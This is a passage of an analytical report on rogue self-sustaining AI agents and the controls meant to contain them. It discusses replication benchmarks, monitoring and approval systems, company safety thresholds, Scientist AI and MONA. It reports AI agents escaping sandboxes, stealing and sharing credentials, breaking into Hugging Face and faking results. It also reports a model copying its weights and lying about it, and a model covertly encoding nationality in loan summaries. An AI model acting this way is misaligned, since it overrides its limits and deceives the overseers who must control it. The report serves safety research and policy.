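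To survive that, an agent would need weights it can run elsewhere, computing power, money to pay for it, and some way to avoid removal. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper on agents that support themselves, describes the process as connected loops in which the agent earns money to cover its running costs, copies itself to new machines, and adapts its behaviour to new conditions.

Hyperdimensional regards running costs as the only built-in limit on how far such agents could spread. The limit is real but may be loose. A one-terabyte model barely fits in the memory of eight high-end chips, which would cost $576 a day to rent at $3 per chip per hour. If those chips can run 20 agents at once, each agent has to earn about $29 a day. A skilled programmer earns that in less than an hour, but agents would compete with one another and with cheap legitimate AI services, which would push down the price of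 honest work. Hyperdimensional expects many agents to turn to crime for that reason.

An agent could also use somebody else's model without paying. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models to hijack as part of a cryptocurrency-mining operation. An agent like this doesn't need its original weights if its notes and tools work with whatever model it finds.

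Whether a population of such agents grows depends on how fast people remove them. Suppose that the agents on each server earn $50 a day more than the server costs to run, and that setting up another server costs $1,000. The agents on each server can then add another every 20 days, so the population grows by 5% a day if nobody removes any. If defenders shut down 4% of the servers each day, the population grows by only 1% a day and doubles in about 70 days. If they shut down 6%, it halves in about the same time.

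So defenders don't have to catch every agent at once to win, but eliminating them all would be slow. At a decline of 1% a day, reducing 1,000 servers to one would take almost two years, and the population could recover at any point if earnings rose or the defenders lost interest.

The Conficker worm, which infected millions of computers from late 2008, posed a similar problem. A group of companies and researchers took over the internet addresses that the worm used to receive orders, so its makers never gained real control of the infected machines. But the group couldn't clean those machines, and many stayed infected for years. The method worked because Conficker depended on outside orders, which a self-directed agent wouldn't need.

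It also takes time to find out that AI agents are behind an attack. In a RAND crisis exercise, participants advised the US president on a huge cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. Only about a week later, in the game's time, did they learn that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. RAND wrote that delay into the scenario, so it isn't evidence of how long attribution would take. But in July, OpenAI took longer than that to connect its own agents to a real attack.

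### How close agents are

UK AISI tested the necessary skills in *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that cover getting resources, stealing weights, copying a model onto new computers and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number fell to 9. Models could rent cloud computers and steal weights from behind simple defences. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies run, and to set up copies that would keep going. AISI concluded that none of the models was a credible threat yet.

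That result is now mostly out of date. By the end of 2025, AISI was reporting that success on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60%. Scores on separate skills can overstate the danger, because replicating in the real world requires an agent to do all of them in sequence. If replication needed four stages and an agent managed each 60% of the time, it would complete all four in only 13% of attempts, though it could try again after failing.

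In September 2026, Hetzscholdt wrote in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032* (2026) that no frontier model could yet replicate itself from start to finish, and named the same two obstacles as RepliBench: identity checks and lasting persistence. This deserves limited weight because it is a commentator's summary, not a test. The July incident provided some evidence from outside the laboratory. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents used exposed passwords to get into four accounts on four other services, then relayed their traffic through one account and stored data in another. Taking over an existing account avoids an identity check because somebody else has already passed it.

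Whether a model would copy its own weights is a separate question from whether it could. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied what it believed were its own weights to another server, then lied about it to researchers posing as its developers. The behaviour appeared when researchers strongly instructed models to pursue a goal. Nothing like it happened in July, when copying the weights wouldn't have helped pass the test.

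The most prominent recent warning is CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*, whose subtitle calls such agents "the pathway to irreversible loss of control". According to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post by an AI agent, the report distinguishes persistent agents, which run outside human control but pursue a fixed, limited goal, from sovereign agents, which pursue their own survival indefinitely. An agent has minimal sovereignty if it can keep itself hosted and change its own goals. Expanded sovereignty consists of five further abilities: getting resources, spreading to more machines, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself. The report holds that "if sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon."

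The distinction is useful for describing the agents in July, whose narrow goal would have ended with the test, but less useful for predicting which agents would be hard to remove. The instrumental convergence argument implies that an agent whose goal is never quite finished has as much reason to stay in operation as one that values survival for itself, even if that goal never changes.

Opinions vary widely on how likely this is. IAPS's *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a policy report, treats a sustained loss of control over rogue agents as a tail risk, one that is unlikely but very serious. Hyperdimensional calls self-sustaining agents inevitable, partly because they don't have to escape. Its author has met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release such agents deliberately. With open weights, these people need nobody's permission. This makes an attempt very likely,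 though it doesn't show that the agents would earn enough to keep running.

### The danger begins before release

Developers use their strongest models internally, often for months before customers get them and sometimes with no plan to release them. This internal deployment puts the most capable agents closest to the things that would be hardest to take back, including the weights, the training code and the machines that run them.

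In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR judged that agents inside leading developers could plausibly start small rogue deployments (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but couldn't make these deployments highly robust.

Internal agents can also have weaker safeguards than the agents customers use. OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the cybersecurity tests that led to the July incident. When it later ran its current monitoring system on the records, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

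A rule that applies when a company releases a model would never have applied to the main model in that incident, because OpenAI didn't intend to release it. Outsiders also have little information about models used internally. CNAS (2026) warned in May that internal use may reduce transparency and create risks that governments find hard to manage. METR's exercise was a serious attempt to fix this, with access to the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Yet each company could redact its own information, and until it approved that information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected such decisions.

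### Can people forget a method?

A published method is usually the hardest of the four to withdraw. In January 2025, DeepSeek described how it trained R1. Within weeks, other groups had reproduced parts of the process on small models, and by then no one could have recalled the paper.

However, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that building a bomb takes skills that people learn from one another and never fully write down, so some of the ability would disappear if designers stopped working and trained no successors. The United States lost some of this kind of knowledge about Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its warheads. When the government wanted more of it in the 2000s, the old plant was gone, few records existed and most of the experts had left. Relearning the process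 took years.

Training a frontier model takes a lot of unwritten skill, which a long halt might erode. But much of the method is in code that anyone can keep, and thousands of people in competing companies practise it daily. An agent that helps with AI research also holds some of the know-how in its weights, so a saved copy can explain the process to whoever runs it after the experts have retired. Restricting the chips needed for training looks more practical than trying to make people forget how to do it.

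### Withdrawals that worked

The clearest example of a successful withdrawal is OpenAI's research model, which the company deactivated after July. It also encrypted the weights and closed them to its own researchers. The circumstances were favorable, because OpenAI held all known copies, wanted to withdraw the model, and had no customers who had ever used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, stayed in use. Its smaller role may justify that, but withdrawing a commercial model would also have cost OpenAI far more.

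Encrypting a model is reversible as long as anyone holds the key. This is partly deliberate, because investigators may need the model again. Retiring a model is also reversible, since the public loses access but the developer can still restart it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists.

Customers can make even this limited withdrawal difficult. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users objected that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. OpenAI was able to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 because nearly everyone had switched to other models. By its own count, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

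A business that turns off an agent may need people to take over its work. If the shop uses an agent for two years, the clerks who knew the old invoice system will have left, and turning the agent off could mean sending no invoices for a month. A hospital or an electricity company in that position might be unable to stop using its agent at all, even if it were known where every copy of the weights was. Operators can stay able to turn an agent off by maintaining a second supplier or a manual procedure and practising the switch, but this costs money every year and competitors may not bother.

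Governments can force a withdrawal as well. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses how the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. Such a block is feasible when customers reach a model through its developer's computers. The reaction abroad focused less on the model's dangers than on the American "kill switch", and it strengthened the case for countries to have their own AI systems. Blocking access therefore gives other governments a reason to prefer models that the US can't turn off, and open weights are the cheapest way to get one.

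## Limits on how agents are deployed

A developer or operator that still controls the machines an agent runs on can narrow the agent's access, cap its spending, have people approve risky steps, and stop it when something looks wrong. Even a small online shop can use most of these measures, but each has known ways of failing, and several failed in July 2026.

### Permissions and budgets

Least privilege is an old rule of computer security that a program should have only the access its job requires. Under this rule, the shop's invoice agent could read the old database and write to the new one, but couldn't log in to anything else. The operator could also issue passwords that expire when the job ends, so the agent doesn't build up access from one job to the next.

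The rule is hard to follow on long jobs because nobody knows at the start what access the agent will need. The invoice agent needed the reporting server late on the second day. Its operator could have granted that access in advance, along with much else the agent never needed, or paused the work to grant it when the need arose. A busy operator will be tempted to grant too much at the start.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent working without human supervision have at most two of three abilities: reading text from untrusted sources, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or sending messages outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker can hide instructions in the text and have the agent send out the data. This is a good rule against attackers, but it gives less protection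 against an agent that misbehaves without outside prompting, because it doesn't need to read a malicious message first.

Limits on time and money reduce how much an agent can do before someone looks at its work. In July, OpenAI's agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked, so shorter runs would probably have caused less trouble. But limits on individual agents don't cap what a group can do in total. At $440 per run, 1,200 agents could spend $528,000 without any of them exceeding its budget, and an agent nearing its limit can leave notes for a successor, as one of OpenAI's did.

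A sudden stop can also do damage. If the invoice agent reaches its limit halfway through converting the real data, the shop's invoices will be split between the databases. Operators therefore need a limit for the whole group and a reserve that lets each agent undo or finish what it has started.

### How much people can approve

Many harnesses pause when an agent requests a risky action and wait for a person to approve it. This works well for one agent with an attentive supervisor. Now suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which requests 20 approvals a day, and each review takes two minutes. The reviews take

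$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 20 \times 2}{60} \approx 667 \text{ hours}$$

every day. That is full-time work for about 83 people. Two minutes isn't much time, either. To judge whether the invoice agent should delete a customer record, a reviewer would have to know that it had found the same customer listed twice the day before.

People who review many permission requests from an agent may stop reading them closely. The best evidence for this comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information shows that it is wrong. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests, but this is weaker evidence because most of those requests may well have been fine.

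In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Someone approving an agent's request is in a similar position, since the agent has already proposed an answer and agreeing takes the least effort.

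Rare dangers are also easy to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for particular objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading commands is a different task, so reviewers' error rates may differ. If 20 of the company's 20,000 daily requests were harmful and reviewers missed 30% of them, they would approve six harmful actions a day.

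This is a reason to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, sending money or publishing software. If one request in 20 is for such an action, reviewers have 1,000 requests a day instead of 20,000. They could spend ten minutes on each, which would take 167 hours of work a day. If all 20 harmful requests were among them, the harmful share would rise from 0.1% to 2%, which should make reviewers more alert. The other actions would go ahead without human approval, and the operator would rely on backups to reverse mistakes.

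It is hard to decide in advance which actions are irreversible. In July, an agent gave stolen credentials to hundreds of other agents by posting them on an internal server. A harness would probably have classed this as an ordinary write to storage, but no one could take the credentials back from the agents that received them. Reviewers also need to see the command that will run, because the agent may describe it incorrectly.

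A second AI model can also reduce the load by reviewing requests first. OpenAI offers such a mode in Codex, its programming agent, where a reviewing model examines actions that need extra permissions, then blocks risky ones or asks the user. In early experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it tested. This was a fairly easy test, though, because those agents weren't trying to deceive a reviewer.

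### Separating agents and identifying them

An operator can give every agent its own login, storage and network rules, so that one agent's discovery doesn't spread to the others. If OpenAI had divided its 1,200 message-board agents into isolated groups of ten, the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials could have passed them to at most nine others. But isolation also keeps agents from collaborating on legitimate work, and that collaboration is often the reason an operator runs several.

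OpenAI has since made its isolation much stronger. It requires untrusted code from models to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. It has also removed some shared services and cut back permissions that were always on. It built offline environments for its frontier training and evaluation.

OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack these defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the red-teaming agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated across supposedly isolated tasks. Finding these flaws in a planned exercise means OpenAI can repair them before they cause an incident. But when a later round of attacks fails, this shows only that OpenAI's current models couldn't escape in the time they were given, and OpenAI is building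 the environment to train models that will be better at escaping.

Separation is easier to enforce with good records. An activity log shows what each agent did, and an identifier on its outside requests lets the people receiving them see which company to contact. Hugging Face could have reached OpenAI much sooner if the attacking traffic had carried an identifier. But the agents were using other people's accounts, and an agent that breaks into a system has no reason to identify itself. Identifiers help most with agents that cause problems by mistake. Over time, they may also help sites treat unidentified agents with more suspicion.

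Logs can also be unreliable. Some of the July transcripts contained faked results, so operators need to record an agent's actions outside its environment, where it can't edit them. With thousands of agents, operators also need an automated system to read the records.

### Automated monitoring

A monitoring system checks agents' actions, and sometimes their written reasoning, and raises an alert when something looks dangerous. Its main practical problem is false alarms. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day, and ten of those million actions are harmful. A monitor that catches nine in ten harmful actions and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless ones would raise about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine would be real. At 30 minutes per alert, staff would need about 500 hours a day to clear them, not much less than they would need to approve requests one by one.

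Adding a second, slower and more careful monitor greatly reduces the number of alerts staff must review. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and passes on nine in ten of the real alerts, staff receive about 18 alerts a day, eight of them real, and need nine hours to review them. However, the system then misses two in ten harmful actions instead of one.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This expanded monitoring works in stages, with detectors that use little computing power passing suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

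The monitoring is expensive enough that a developer that skipped it could run about a fifth more agents for the same money. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that this cost will reduce profit margins and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models.

Monitoring also depends on the agent's behaviour looking suspicious to the monitor. It works well when the agent writes down what it intends, and less well when the agent doesn't write down what it is considering. A monitor built from a similar model may also adopt the agent's point of view, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did when it read the July transcripts.

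### Stopping an agent in time

An alert is useful only if someone can stop the agent. OpenAI has built a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on its research machines. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system itself breaks down.

OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts is meant to prevent a repeat of 27 June, when staff let the run continue after an alert. The system pages safety, security and research staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June responders would have needed a reason to stop the run.

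The system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of first detecting something, so a pause may come about an hour after detection. That would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took several hours to get from their first commands on Hugging Face's servers to administrator access. The margin will shrink as agents get faster. The pause also depends on people following the rule, since OpenAI was still working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to the alert.

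The rule can't limit the time before the first detection, either. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that an agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox and run for two and a half hours. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the company now stops a job automatically, without a human decision, if its monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. An automatic stop makes sense for a condition that should never occur, but using one for vaguer suspicions would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

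Stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop everything the agent has started. A script the agent left on someone else's server will keep running until the owner finds it.

### The pause in training

OpenAI also slowed its own development. Right after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of job before letting it resume, and moved safety research to the new environments first.

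By 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". By 23 October, it was resuming frontier training.

The pause shows that a leading developer can stop for a while even when no law requires it. It is weaker evidence that a developer would stop without a public embarrassment, or would stop for a year.

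*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because nobody yet knows how to make such an argument as rigorous for AI as it is in those industries.

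### Teaching an agent to give up

Many of the July agents had tasks they couldn't complete as intended. OpenAI is therefore training its agents to stop safely when a task is impossible.

Microsoft proposes a similar rule for its own models in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. It would require a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

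Telling an agent to report failure when its only remaining options are forbidden is more useful here than telling it to do so when a task seems too hard. An agent often can't tell whether a task is impossible or just very hard, and it is less useful if it gives up too early. It can more easily notice that all its remaining options are forbidden. At least one of the July agents recognised that the attack was outside its instructions and continued anyway. Under Microsoft's rule, it should have reported failure at that point.

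Knowing the rule evidently wasn't enough for that agent, and a written code will help only if training makes a model follow it under pressure. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training when it published it, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Companies will also be tempted to weaken the rule for commercial reasons, because customers notice when an agent fails but may never find out that a successful one used a password it shouldn't have.

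### Staged access and company thresholds

An operator can start an agent on small jobs, or with a few vetted users, and give it more freedom as it builds a record of good behavior. That record has the same limits as any test. Even 1,000 jobs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 0.3%, and an agent that behaves well with little access may behave differently with more.

Frontier developers apply a similar idea to whole models by naming capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. The current documents are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which OpenAI plans to revise. None sets its limits by time horizon. The main thresholds relevant to long-horizon agents concern AI research.

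| Company | Threshold for AI research | What the company must do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Publish risk reports with outside review, log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment systematically, and pursue ambitious security research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
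| OpenAI | High: the model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. Critical: a "superhuman research-scientist" agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months | High: reduce the risks sufficiently before deployment. Critical: have safeguards during development too, and halt until it has specified adequate ones | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
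| Google DeepMind | Acceleration: "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Automation: the model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at comparable cost | Make a safety case before external release or high-risk internal use. It recommends RAND's security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation | The "appropriate governance function" |

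Two lower thresholds describe the behaviour of agents more directly. Anthropic's covers widely trusted systems that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic then has to report on its models' abilities and tendencies and on how it monitors them. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company then has to assess the risk periodically, including the risk from internal use, and add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable.

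OpenAI's framework has no comparable threshold and classifies long-range autonomy as a subject for research. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, does list loss of control among its risk tiers.

### Have the companies crossed their own lines?

Anthropic considers progress to have doubled when one year brings the gains that two years would have brought at the earlier rate. METR's estimate for Anthropic's models, 1.9 times, uses a different baseline, but it is close enough to the threshold that the choice of baseline could determine whether progress counts as doubled. Anthropic (2026) had already acknowledged in February that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached its earlier research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like.

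In July, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI makes it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic reasons that AI may only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes, in which case progress won't keep accelerating. This is a fair way to define runaway acceleration, but it means that a company could depend on AI for much of its research and still be below the threshold, until its models could replace the whole research staff.

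OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold raised the same kind of doubt. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, one level below Critical. After the July attack, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical ability in its next model, Astra, and *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The rating required stronger safeguards but didn't prevent release, and Astra is now among the strongest public models.

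At all three companies, insiders make the decision. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that the system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. A review of Google DeepMind's document, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the document's governance section thin. That seems right, since the framework never names the body that decides.

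Anthropic has gone furthest towards outside scrutiny. It must obtain an external review when a report covers a model above the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. It also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. But the reviewers can only comment, and the chief executive can go ahead despite their objections.

Such rules also depend on the people who apply them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

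### Internal models

The frameworks cover released models better than internal ones, although the gap is narrowing. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against its thresholds before the first external release. The company's safeguards for AI-research risks also apply to high-risk internal use, but it doesn't require them for further development. It could therefore keep training a model that had crossed a threshold while the safety case was still unfinished.

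Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering released models and some internal ones, including any that do large-scale research autonomously. At the current pace, time horizons roughly triple in six months. To cover the period between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. This improves on rules that apply only at release, but the company may have been using the model for weeks before the analysis is published.

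OpenAI's framework covered development in principle, because a model rated Critical needs safeguards even before deployment. That requirement did not apply in July because the company had not rated the main model Critical. The monitoring rules it adopted afterwards apply to models in training, the stage at which the incident began.

### Competition

All three companies make some commitments conditional on what other developers do. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind may consider whether similar models with weaker protections are already available when it judges whether a release is acceptable. Anthropic separates its own plans from the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and says it can't commit to those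 measures on its own.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model above the research threshold does it promise to delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors if all of them can make strong safety arguments. Neither promise applies in the more likely case, where several close rivals have uneven safeguards. Anthropic could still choose to pause. If a decision to go ahead relied heavily on what competitors were doing, its board and the trust that elects most of the directors would have to approve it.

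## Designs that avoid long-term agency

Permissions, monitors and company thresholds do not change the agent. If it has learned to pursue long-term goals, these safeguards have to contain it for as long as it runs. Some researchers would rather build systems that do useful work without long-term goals, which would remove the main reason to expect power-seeking.

A month-long research project is a hard test for such designs because it seems to need a long-term plan. Suppose a laboratory has four weeks to find a compound that kills a drug-resistant bacterium. That allows four rounds of experiments, and the results of each should shape the next. A long-horizon agent would keep the plan in its notes, order the compounds and revise the plan as results came in. Zitnik's *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) points out that each test in such work is slow, costly and only partly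 informative, whereas a program can check many mathematical results almost immediately.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which is meant to understand the world without acting on it. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. LawZero, the nonprofit developing the design, says in its overview *The Scientist AI* that agency depends on what a system can affect, how far it pursues goals and how intelligent it is. LawZero plans to limit the first two and increase intelligence.

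The fullest technical account is Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Here an Explainer proposes statements that bear on a question, and a Predictor gives probabilities. The Predictor approximates

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $P_0$ is a broad starting belief about how the world works, $D_n$ is a fixed set of $n$ observations, and $y$ is the statement in question, given the context $x$.

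Suppose a chemist asks whether a compound will kill a bacterium. The Explainer might propose the statement "the compound gets through the cell wall". The Predictor might give this a 30% chance of being true, and give the compound a 60% chance of working if it gets through and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance that the compound works is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 19%. The chemist can see that the cell wall is the main problem and look for a way around it.

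Bengio and colleagues argue that such probabilities can also guide the choice of experiments, without an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose two explanations for why a compound failed are equally likely. A $1,000 test that identifies the right one 90% of the time gives an average of 0.53 bits of information, and a $3,000 test that is right 99% of the time gives 0.92 bits, so the cheaper test gives more information per dollar. A short program can rank tests this way, and a person can decide which to run.

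### Leaving the goals out

A language model learns by imitating text written by people who had goals. Scientist AI's training data would instead record most sentences as things that somebody said. If a company's press release describes a compound as safe, the data would include only the fact that the company made this claim on a certain date. The Predictor would have to estimate separately the probability that the compound is safe. It should therefore learn to explain why people say things, including when they are lying, without learning to talk as they do.

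Bengio and colleagues call the second safeguard consequence invariance. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. If it did, training could favour a Predictor whose forecasts made the world easier to predict. Later events can enter the training data only as ordinary observations for a future Predictor.

Some forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. A widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail, while a reassuring one can keep it open, so either forecast may be correct if published. The design leaves the choice between them to the scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor. Someone still has to write the rule for choosing one future over another, but people can at least inspect that rule.

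The scaffold also holds any goal the system has been given. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and preset thresholds determine whether the patch is installed, sent to a person for approval or blocked.

In the 2026 design, this guardrail compares the log-odds of harm with and without releasing an answer. If releasing it would raise the chance of a particular harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. The guardrail would withhold the answer if its threshold were 1 and release it if the threshold were 3.

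Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail. Causing such harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, and they expect few possible Predictors to make them. If $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply this share, then

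$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

As an illustration, if $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The bound is nearly true by definition, so the argument depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small, which nobody has measured. Consequence invariance removes the most obvious reason for $C$ to be large, but $C$ could still be large if the features that make a network good at predicting scheming people also made it more likely to scheme.

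### How far the work has got

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The Gates Foundation gave it a grant in August, and LawZero (2025) named drug discovery as one of the intended uses.

In 2026 Scientist AI was still mostly a specification. The July safety case sets requirements for turning raw text into labelled records but no finished algorithm for doing so. It also assumes, without testing on a working system, that the Predictor will understand statements of fact in fields where nearly all its data consists of claims. The design requires training a Predictor from scratch, which could be expensive, though the paper suggests researchers could get early evidence by adapting an existing language model.

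LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) limits its safety case to the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals. The safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor, although LawZero is now working on agentic extensions. The announcement also says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true of the Predictor, but laboratories also care how much work an AI can do without supervision, and the design gives up some of that.

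### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Another approach keeps the agent but changes what training rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describe "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an early step if it leads to reward later, so an agent can learn to set up a trick several steps ahead. MONA scores each step separately:

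$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. Training ignores all later rewards, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0.

When the discount factor γ is 0, later returns give the agent no reason to acquire a resource, so it learns to do so only if the overseer's approval outweighs any immediate loss of reward. It could therefore learn to order a chemical it will need in three weeks, because a chemist would see why it was needed, but it shouldn't learn to collect administrators' passwords unless the overseer approves of that too.

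### The loan experiment

In one experiment, a small Gemini model handled invented loan applications in two steps. It first summarised an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only that summary. A second model read the summaries and penalised any reference to nationality.

The researchers constructed the data so that nationality was the best predictor of the rewarded answer. Accepting applicants whose income exceeded their expenses and rejecting the rest matched that answer 70% of the time, while accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones matched it every time. A match scored 1 and a mismatch scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used it could reach 1.

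With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored well above 0.4, although its average penalty for mentioning nationality was less than 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, its performance fell sharply. It had learned to covertly signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It wrote that a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 had a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an English teacher with the same figures had "very little disposable income".

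The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. If a slanted summary raises the reward for the decision from 0.4 to 1, ordinary training credits the summary with the extra 0.6. Under MONA, the summary's reward depends only on the second model's evaluation, which is the same for slanted and neutral summaries, so training does not favour slanted ones.

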